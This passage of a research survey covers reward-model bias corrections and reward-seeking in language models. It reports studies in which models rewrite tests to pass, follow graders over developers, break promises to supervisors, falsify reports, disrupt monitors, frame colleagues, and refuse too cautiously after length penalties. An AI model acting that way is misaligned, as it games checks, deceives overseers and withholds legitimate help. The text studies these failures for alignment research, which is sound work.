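In a contaminated success, the benefit of the correction outweighs the damage from the other shortcut. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. In the example with squared length, harmful substitution becomes contaminated success when the audit responses are very short instead of average length.

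These labels can mislead in two ways. They don't depend on the corrected feature itself, so the case just mentioned is labeled a contaminated success even though the "correction" makes responses longer. Any change in another shortcut also counts as substitution, even a decrease. In several of the examples that Lamparth and colleagues label as substitution, the trained model exploits the second shortcut less than before, so no new exploit has replaced the old one.

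### From length to confidence

A small example shows how a real substitution can happen. Let the proxy be $V + L + C$, where $V$ is the true reward, $L$ is length and $C$ is how confident the response sounds. Among the starting model's responses, all three are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer responses contain more hedging, so $L$ and $C$ have a correlation of −0.5. Longer responses are also slightly better, so $L$ and $V$ have a correlation of 0.25. $C$ and $V$ are uncorrelated.

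Under the exact RLHF solution, training moves the average of each variable by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the averages after training are:

| | Trained on $V + L + C$ | Trained on $V + C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Confidence | 1 | 2 |
| True reward | 2.5 | 2 |

The correction fixes the length problem, but the model's confidence doubles and its true reward falls. The original and corrected rewards give confidence the same weight, but the reward for length had been limiting confidence because long answers tend to hedge. Removing that reward let confidence rise. This differs from the shift that Khani and Liang found in classifiers, where deleting one shortcut raised the weight on another. Inspecting the weights would have revealed their shift, but not the rise in confidence here.

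### Why the audit cannot settle it

In their main theorem, Lamparth and colleagues show that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. They prove this by constructing four cases that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes.

We can show how by adapting the example above. We keep the proxy $V + L + C$ and the correction that removes $L$, and audit both on responses where the three variables are independent. We vary only the starting model, by changing how length correlates with confidence and with true reward among its responses. Removing $L$ from the proxy changes average confidence by $-\mathrm{Corr}(L,C)/\beta$ and average true reward by $-\mathrm{Corr}(L,V)/\beta$.

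| $\mathrm{Corr}(L,C)$ | $\mathrm{Corr}(L,V)$ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | +1 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

The audit responses, their features, both scores and the true reward are the same in every row, so accuracy, win rates, correlations and any other statistic computed from the audit are also the same. Adding more test questions or features to the audit doesn't help tell the rows apart, since they differ only in the starting model.

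This proves that audits can't guarantee an outcome, but they may still be informative in typical cases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting behaviour was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

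The proof also requires that the audit responses not come from the starting model. If they do, and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each response by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ to estimate what training would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but note that the estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model favours responses that the starting model rarely writes, which is when reward hacking is most worrying.

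Tests that use only rankings, such as accuracy on pairs, also miss changes in the spread of the scores. These changes matter because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. A correction can widen the spread as well as shrink it. In one example by Lamparth and colleagues, subtracting length raises the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2. Training on these scores is like rescaling them to the original spread and lowering $\beta$ by about a fifth.

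A second theorem shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome from the responses of the two trained models, their true rewards, and a list of the spurious features. Because the outcomes are defined by averages over those responses, the theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it specifies what a developer has to measure. It also covers DPO, since it needs only a model from before the correction and one from after. In practice, the true reward is the hardest of these to measure, so evaluators have to use a stand-in such as accuracy on factual questions.

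### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, minus a length penalty:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the response, so $\lambda = 8$ deducts 8 points per 100 tokens. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and trained every run for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, in this case four.

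They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each model had to write its own answer and state the probability that it was right. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
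| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence in right over wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the larger penalty, responses became shorter and multiple-choice accuracy held up, but the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly and stated more confidence. It also became worse at telling which of its answers were right, as measured by AUROC, the chance that it states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution.

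Most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within or near the range expected from chance.

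The experiment doesn't establish that accuracy fell because the model was pursuing confidence. A length penalty can hurt performance even if the model has no second shortcut. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers the performance of reasoning models, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. Trivia answers are short anyway, so insufficient length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a harsh penalty might harm a small model in other ways.

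The penalty may also have been much larger than the bias. Lamparth and colleagues chose its size by hand instead of fitting it to the reward model's reliance on length. A fitted penalty might have caused less damage, or none.

Their reading draws support from Fein and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models penalise hedged answers. A length penalty also discourages hedging. Lamparth and colleagues expect the reward model to favour confidence in the responses that the trained model actually writes, but they did not test this, so that evidence is still missing. Another useful test would penalise both length and confident wording. If accuracy recovered, the case for substitution would be much stronger.

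### Other models and other penalties

The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and results elsewhere are mixed. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the same kind of penalty and a different reward model. Late in training, the models began refusing too cautiously, which lowered the quality of their responses. This looks like substitution onto another feature, but Miao and colleagues gave only examples of the refusals and did not compare them with those of an unpenalised model.

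Luc Feron and a co-author found milder effects in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths with a penalty on the length of the reasoning. The models took some lazy shortcuts, but none that the pair found very concerning. The models also became more faithful on a test of whether their written reasoning acknowledged a hint they had received. A maths answer can be checked directly, so a reward for maths probably leaves fewer other shortcuts to exploit than a learned reward does.

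Together, these results suggest that a strong length penalty can shift a model onto another shortcut. They do not show how often this happens or which shortcut the model will adopt.

### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections, the linear projection of Fein and colleagues and the calibration of Huang and colleagues. They had five reward models pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. On average, only the projection reduced the reliance on length within prompts. Results for individual reward models show that the calibration also had opposite effects on different tasks.

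| Reward model | Length correlation, open-ended: before → after | Length correlation, maths: before → after | Open-ended win rate (%) | Maths accuracy (%): before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4 | 32.8 → 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7 | 71.5 → 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1 | 68.3 → 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2 | 71.9 → 71.3 |
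| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2 | 65.8 → 66.2 |

The correlations are within prompts, and the length-adjusted win rate compares the responses chosen after calibration with those chosen before. After calibration, the four newer reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers on open-ended prompts and to longer answers on maths problems. The maths result probably arises because hard problems get long answers with low scores. A curve of score against length, fitted across problems, then slopes downwards, and subtracting it rewards longer answers within each problem.

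Two of the five win rates are significantly below 50% and two are significantly above, but all five are within two percentage points of 50%. The length adjustment is imperfect, so changes in length alone could account for some of these differences. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other shortcuts, so the failures could be either substitution or overcorrection. They used the same untuned setting for every reward model.

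Huang and colleagues had reported much better results, with DPO on the calibrated rewards raising length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points compared with DPO on the uncalibrated ones. Calibration can clearly help, but a developer can't predict whether it will just from seeing that it removed the overall correlation.

### Length and sycophancy

Substitution requires the corrected feature to be correlated with other shortcuts. To look for such a link, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that an AI judge labelled as endorsing the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty on responses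 like these would slightly favour endorsement.

The link depends on how one measures sycophancy. In a separate query, the models also gave a one-word verdict on each post, and that verdict had no reliable association with the length of the full response. In other settings the link may be reversed, since flattery can also make a response longer. The GRPO experiment showed no clear effect either. When a user objected, the model abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of its right answers at the three penalties. The rate was already 65% before training, which left less room for an increase.

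### The evidence in thirty published works

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough to confirm a success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of these it fell only in the new tests described above. Another 12 reported better results after training or selection but did not measure enough other shortcuts. The other 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a model's behaviour. None of the 30 measured confidence after training.

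This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the methods failed. The standard is new, so earlier researchers could not have known to meet it. Crome, the method by Srivastava and colleagues, came closer to meeting it than most. It raised a length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, and in a separate test, refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 0.7 percentage points. Most developers would accept that result, whether it was a clean success or a slightly contaminated one.

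### What counts as spurious

The outcomes depend on which features count as spurious. Under the definition that Lamparth and colleagues use, feature $i$ is spurious if it adds nothing to a prediction of the true reward $R$ from the prompt and the other listed features:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which other features are on the list. If long answers are better only because they are more thorough, length is spurious when thoroughness is on the list and relevant when it isn't. The definition also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is sometimes impossible, since a three-word answer can't contain ten bullet points.

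Agreement with the user is relevant under this definition, so a shift towards agreeing with everyone would count as substitution only if the list contained a narrower feature, such as agreement with false claims. Confidence has the same problem, since designers want a model to sound confident when it has good reason to be. Measuring only average confidence can hide a failure, because a model could become more confident when wrong and less confident when right while keeping the same average.

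Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length is partly informative and that their definition would usually class it as relevant. They call the framework conservative because it therefore misses some substitutions. They also argue that the framework still applies when someone corrects a feature, because correcting a feature amounts to declaring it spurious. This fairly describes what developers do, but developers may be wrong about the feature. Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, so preference data alone may not reveal the mistake.

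No one can be sure that the list is complete, either. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, searched automatically for biases in the same Skywork reward model that the GRPO experiment used. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger AI judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to list, and an invented quotation from a named official.

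### Checks for a corrected reward

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a set of checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias. Most of them require a second round of training or selection, which costs more than an audit but can be short:

- **Compare behaviour.** Train a model on the original reward and another on the corrected one, or use each reward to pick the best of many responses. Estimate the change in true reward with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
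- **Measure other shortcuts.** Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the new responses, including the features that the correction did not target.
- **Work within prompts.** Measure reliance by comparing responses to the same prompt, because training and selection make the same comparison.
- **Report the spread of the scores** before and after the correction, or rescale them, so that a change in the effective KL penalty doesn't look like an effect of removing the feature.
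- **Change the starting model.** Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- **Change the audit data.** Fit the correction on at least two sets of responses, such as one labelled by people and one by AI, and see whether the outcome changes.
- **Try weaker corrections** if the true reward falls. If subtracting part of the fitted amount raises the true reward, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

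The last check can show that a correction is harmful without showing why. In the worked example, removing half the length term lowers true reward by 0.25 and removing all of it lowers true reward by 0.5, so no fraction helps. The example defines length as spurious, and the loss occurs only because the starting model's longer answers happen to be better. A developer would be right to abandon the correction for that starting model, but the loss doesn't show that length itself matters.

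Even a correction that passes every check supports only a limited claim, which Lamparth and colleagues word as "no substitution within the measured panel".

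## Splitting the goals of the trained model itself

Suppose a language model in training has to fix a faulty program, and instead rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. Developers might want to keep the model's goal of doing the task and remove its goal of getting a high score from the automated grader. They would first have to establish that the model has these two separate goals, because a language model's goals are not written down as a formula that anyone can read and break into terms.

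### Behaviour, goals and planning

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an agent's behaviour does not determine its goals. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, the agent's action in each situation, and has to find a pair that satisfies

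$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs satisfy this for any policy. The agent could be a perfect planner whose goal is to do exactly what it does. It could be a set of habits with no goal. It could also be a planner whose goals are the opposite of the perfect planner's and that always picks the worst action for achieving them. The model that rewrote the tests might have the goal of passing tests and plan well, or have the goal of producing a working program and plan badly.

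Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not help here. Any pair that reproduces the policy must contain at least as much information as the policy. The three strange pairs contain hardly anything more, so no other pair can be much simpler. A realistic account of a person, with sensible goals and particular human mistakes, is probably more complicated. An observer therefore needs an assumption about which actions are mistakes, and cannot get it from the behaviour or from a preference for simplicity.

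Developers know more than this observer because they can inspect the network, retrain it, and test it in situations they choose. But they still need a hypothesis about what kind of goals training produces.

### Many influences instead of two goals

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Reward only updates the network, making the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If it later works out that a button delivers the reward, it has no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened a habit of acting for the sake of reward.

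Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, such as the colour red in the mazes where every door was red. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success, yet people do not mainly pursue it.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed a related account of human values called shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises human values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and activated in particular contexts. For example, when a friend's smile is rewarding, the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, grow stronger in similar contexts.

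If training shapes language models in this way, a coding model may have one influence towards making tests pass, another towards following the user's instructions, and many narrower ones. These influences need not divide into intended and unintended ones. An influence towards passing tests is useful while the tests are sound and the model can only edit the program, but it leads to cheating when the model can edit the tests.

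Some researchers now prefer this vocabulary for language models. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that it may fit the training process better than existing terms do. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, often only in certain contexts. Betley takes the definition from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, in which a pattern's chance of surviving training depends on how strongly training selects for the resulting behaviour and how likely the pattern was to begin with.

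The second factor weakens Turner's argument as it applies to today's models. A robot trained from scratch has no thoughts about reward to reinforce, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner had not analysed that case. He also acknowledged that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since such thinking could help with tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

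### Setting the grader against the developer

When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that aims for a high grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which these beliefs affect the model's behaviour. This definition does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

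To change the models' beliefs, the team fine-tuned them on invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They did not state the preferences in a prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the model could not copy that behaviour from them.

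The team first tried changing a model's beliefs about one authority at a time, but this failed because changing one belief also changed related ones. They had trained a model to follow OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to serve users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

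The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers a feature, such as comprehensions, while developers prefer the alternative, explicit loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the feature in a share $q_1$ of its answers and the second in a share $q_2$, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

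A positive value means that the model follows the grader more than the developers.

This is a difference between two influences, so it doesn't show the size of either. Suppose that learning the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by $g$ in the preferred direction, that learning the developers' preference shifts them by $d$, and that the shifts add. Then $\Delta = 2(g-d)$. A model with $g = 3$ and $d = 2$ has the same $\Delta$ as one with $g = 1$ and $d = 0$, though the developers' preference has no effect on the second. The method can also test whether the influences add. If they do, the gap between grader and user plus the gap between user and developers must equal the gap between grader and developers.

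Højmark and colleagues used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law as a control that should matter little. Besides comprehensions, they tested the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two styles of error handling. None of these choices has a right answer. They described each authority's preference in about 4,600 documents and matched the amount and tone of text for opposing authorities.

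Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For the version trained to please the grader, reversing the preferences of grader and users changed the use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The results were worse for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, but the method is still less well validated for users than for the other authorities.

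### How the gap grew during training

The main test used four checkpoints from different stages of a single capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the team fine-tuned 36 copies to cover every pair of authorities, every coding feature and both directions, then tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader's lead over all three rivals (users, leadership and European law) grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. Growth in the grader's influence on the model is a simpler explanation than that its developers had lost influence over it, because the second explanation requires the influence of all three rivals to have fallen by similar amounts. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but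 mixed on ordinary agentic coding and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

The promise task also let the team test whether a model would break a promise, which is more serious than how it uses quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. The documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

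| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. The large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The same tendency to follow the grader led the model to break promises in one condition and keep them in the other, so it would be hard to label the tendency itself dishonest.

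Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the test files. Before that training, switching which authority preferred comprehensions in short Python tasks shifted gpt-oss-120b's use of them towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. After the training, the average shift was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned something broader than editing them.

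The o3 result comes from one run and may not hold for others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they needed many attempts to find documents that changed behaviour reliably. Olmo may lack the tendency, or it may not have recalled the new beliefs during the tasks.

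Even where the method works, it separates the two goals only when they lead to different actions. If a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, and the grader rewards the intended behaviour, training does not penalise the model. The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add examples on which it fails. This has limited effect on reward-seeking, because every added example is graded too, and a reward-seeking model adapts to the new grades. Some models also recognise that they are being tested. In one case that Højmark and colleagues quote, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as an evaluation and wrote the code that users preferred.

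Evidence from a model's internals could help where its behaviour is uninformative. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which the model had distinct internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to hack. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The lower reward might mean that the model cheated less, which would be a reason to remove the representation, or that representing the grader had also helped it do the task, which would be a reason to keep it.

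### When varied training favours reward-seeking

A trait can become more common in training even if nothing rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $T$ is a trait of a response and $w$ is the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability before rescaling, the average of the trait changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,T)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

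This rule resembles the covariance rule for true reward under a weaker KL penalty, but it applies step by step. In the paper's artificial example, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet traits positively correlated with quality still spread and traits negatively correlated with it declined. A trait that no action displayed could neither spread nor decline.

For example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and each round of training scales the probability of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate. The share of attempts that think about the grader rises to 11.8% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. The rise is the same whether thinking about the grader causes the extra success or merely tends to accompany careful work. The reward might be exactly what the developers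 intended, in which case it has no unintended part they could subtract to prevent this.

In practice, the other attempts improve too, and the advantage may disappear before the trait has spread far. The forum post *Physics of RL* includes this effect in a toy model. In each attempt, the model either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific skills. Both routes can eventually reach perfect performance, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves fast enough to overtake the other route.

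When a model trains on many tasks, what it learns on one also affects the others. Asking what a grader will check applies to both debugging and writing a sonnet, while knowing how to find a particular bug is little use for the sonnet. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, adding varied tasks makes it more likely to become dominant. A model that starts with a lower chance of reward-seeking needs more variety before this happens. In simulations, plotting the variety needed against the starting chance on logarithmic scales gave roughly a straight line.

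The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task does not improve the attempts that involve thinking about reward. One commenter objected that the post's model should also account for the effort each skill takes. If seeking reward on a task still requires all the task-specific skill, the commenter argued, reward-seeking adds effort for no gain, and training should remove it. The commenter added that arithmetic transfers widely without being reward-seeking, so wide transfer alone does not identify the trait that developers fear.

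Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, generalises such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it in several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This is because adding environments leaves less practice on each, so task-specific skills are weaker. Developers usually vary training to stop models from learning shortcuts that work on only a few tasks, but doing so could encourage a more general shortcut.

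Two models trained on the same reward can also end up with different motives because they started out differently. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which training gives more reinforcement to strategies that a model already tries often. Motives other than wanting reward can also fit the same training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that wants a high reward on the current task from one that wants training to reinforce its particular action, and from several others. A developer who removed one of these motives could find another in its place that had produced the same behaviour throughout training.

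### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of some ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and trained them on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly on unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because the training tasks did not involve the other behaviour. If cheating on tests were a separate part of a model's goals, learning to cheat would have left its conduct elsewhere unchanged.

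Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and environments are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. It used programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit early and count as a success. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about them from about 70,000 synthetic documents.

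All four models learned to cheat under most settings of the KL penalty when given the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did when trained on the documents. The table gives rates of misaligned behaviour, in percent, for prompted runs that were among the worst the team found and for every document-trained run that learned to cheat.

| Model and setting | Average over six evaluations | Disrupts a monitor | Frames a colleague |
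|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

Learning to cheat spread to other behaviour, but unevenly. In the first document-trained run of Olmo 7B, framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the average. GPT-OSS 20B mostly disrupted the monitor instead. If cheating had switched on a single "misaligned" component, the two models would have misbehaved in more similar ways.

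Some of the misalignment may not come from cheating. The documents alone raised average misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when it trained in the same environments with the loopholes closed. When the team accidentally combined the documents and the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned on average. The results support a link between cheating and wider misconduct in some models, but its strength and form depend on the model and on how it learned to cheat.

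### Changing what cheating means

One response to this spread is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting loopholes is acceptable, then remove that instruction when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this prevented most of the wider misalignment, even though their models still learned to cheat.

The usual explanation is that a model generalises from what an act implies about whoever performs it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before training there is a 5% probability that the model behaves like a habitual cheat and a 95% probability that it behaves like a rule-follower. The cheat exploits a loophole 80% of the time, whatever the instructions are. The rule-follower exploits it 2% of the time without permission and 70% of the time with permission. After one unpermitted exploit, the probability of the cheat rises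 from 5% to 68%. After one permitted exploit, it rises only to 6%, because a rule-follower would often have done the same. Reinforcing the permitted exploit therefore does little to encourage cheating in other situations.

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged and changes the stated intention to match it. Højmark and colleagues describe this as reducing the discrepancy between intended and rewarded behaviour. The method doesn't involve identifying or removing an unwanted goal, so developers don't need to know where the network stores one.

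The method did not clearly work in the UK replication. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six additions to the prompt, including a request to cheat, a statement that cheating was acceptable, and an instruction not to cheat. The model learned to cheat with all of them, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. But it disrupted the monitor and framed a colleague most often with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The team ran each prompt only once and used a KL penalty that they later suspected of suppressing misalignment, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

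Another risk is that the unwanted behaviour survives in some contexts. Højmark and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common interventions of this kind can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model that has learned to cheat when a prompt permits it might do so again when a user's request resembles that prompt. A comment on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* proposes making the context distinctive. Developers would tag part of training as practice in skills, and teach the model beforehand that pursuing reward ruthlessly in tagged episodes has little bearing on how it should act elsewhere. This would rely on the model keeping the two contexts apart.

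### Subtracting a behaviour from the weights

Contrastive weight steering does try to subtract the unwanted behaviour. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger describe it in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). Starting from one model with weights $\theta$, they fine-tune one copy to show a behaviour such as sycophancy and another to show its opposite. If the copies end with weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, the corrected model is

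$$\theta' = \theta - k\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

where $k$ sets the strength. Anything that both copies learned in the same way, such as the format of the examples, cancels in the difference. Unlike activation steering, which adds a direction while the model runs, this makes a permanent change throughout the network.

Fierro and Roger found that weight steering often carried over to new kinds of prompts better than activation steering, changing behaviour more before general capabilities suffered. When training on a task had made a model more sycophantic, weight steering partly reversed the sycophancy and kept the gains on the task. So subtraction can be useful even if the behaviour has no component of its own.

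Subtracting the change in weights from the training stage that caused a problem would avoid the need for two extra copies, but for sycophancy that stage is hard to find. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In SmolLM3, it reduced how often the model abandoned right answers from 53% to 48%, so undoing that stage might make the problem worse.

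Contrasting two copies of the model doesn't require knowing when the behaviour arose, but what the contrast captures depends on the training examples. As with directions in the activations, contrasting all agreement with all disagreement would also reduce warranted agreement. To target only false agreement, both copies need to be trained on examples in which the user is right and the model agrees, so that the effect of those examples cancels out.
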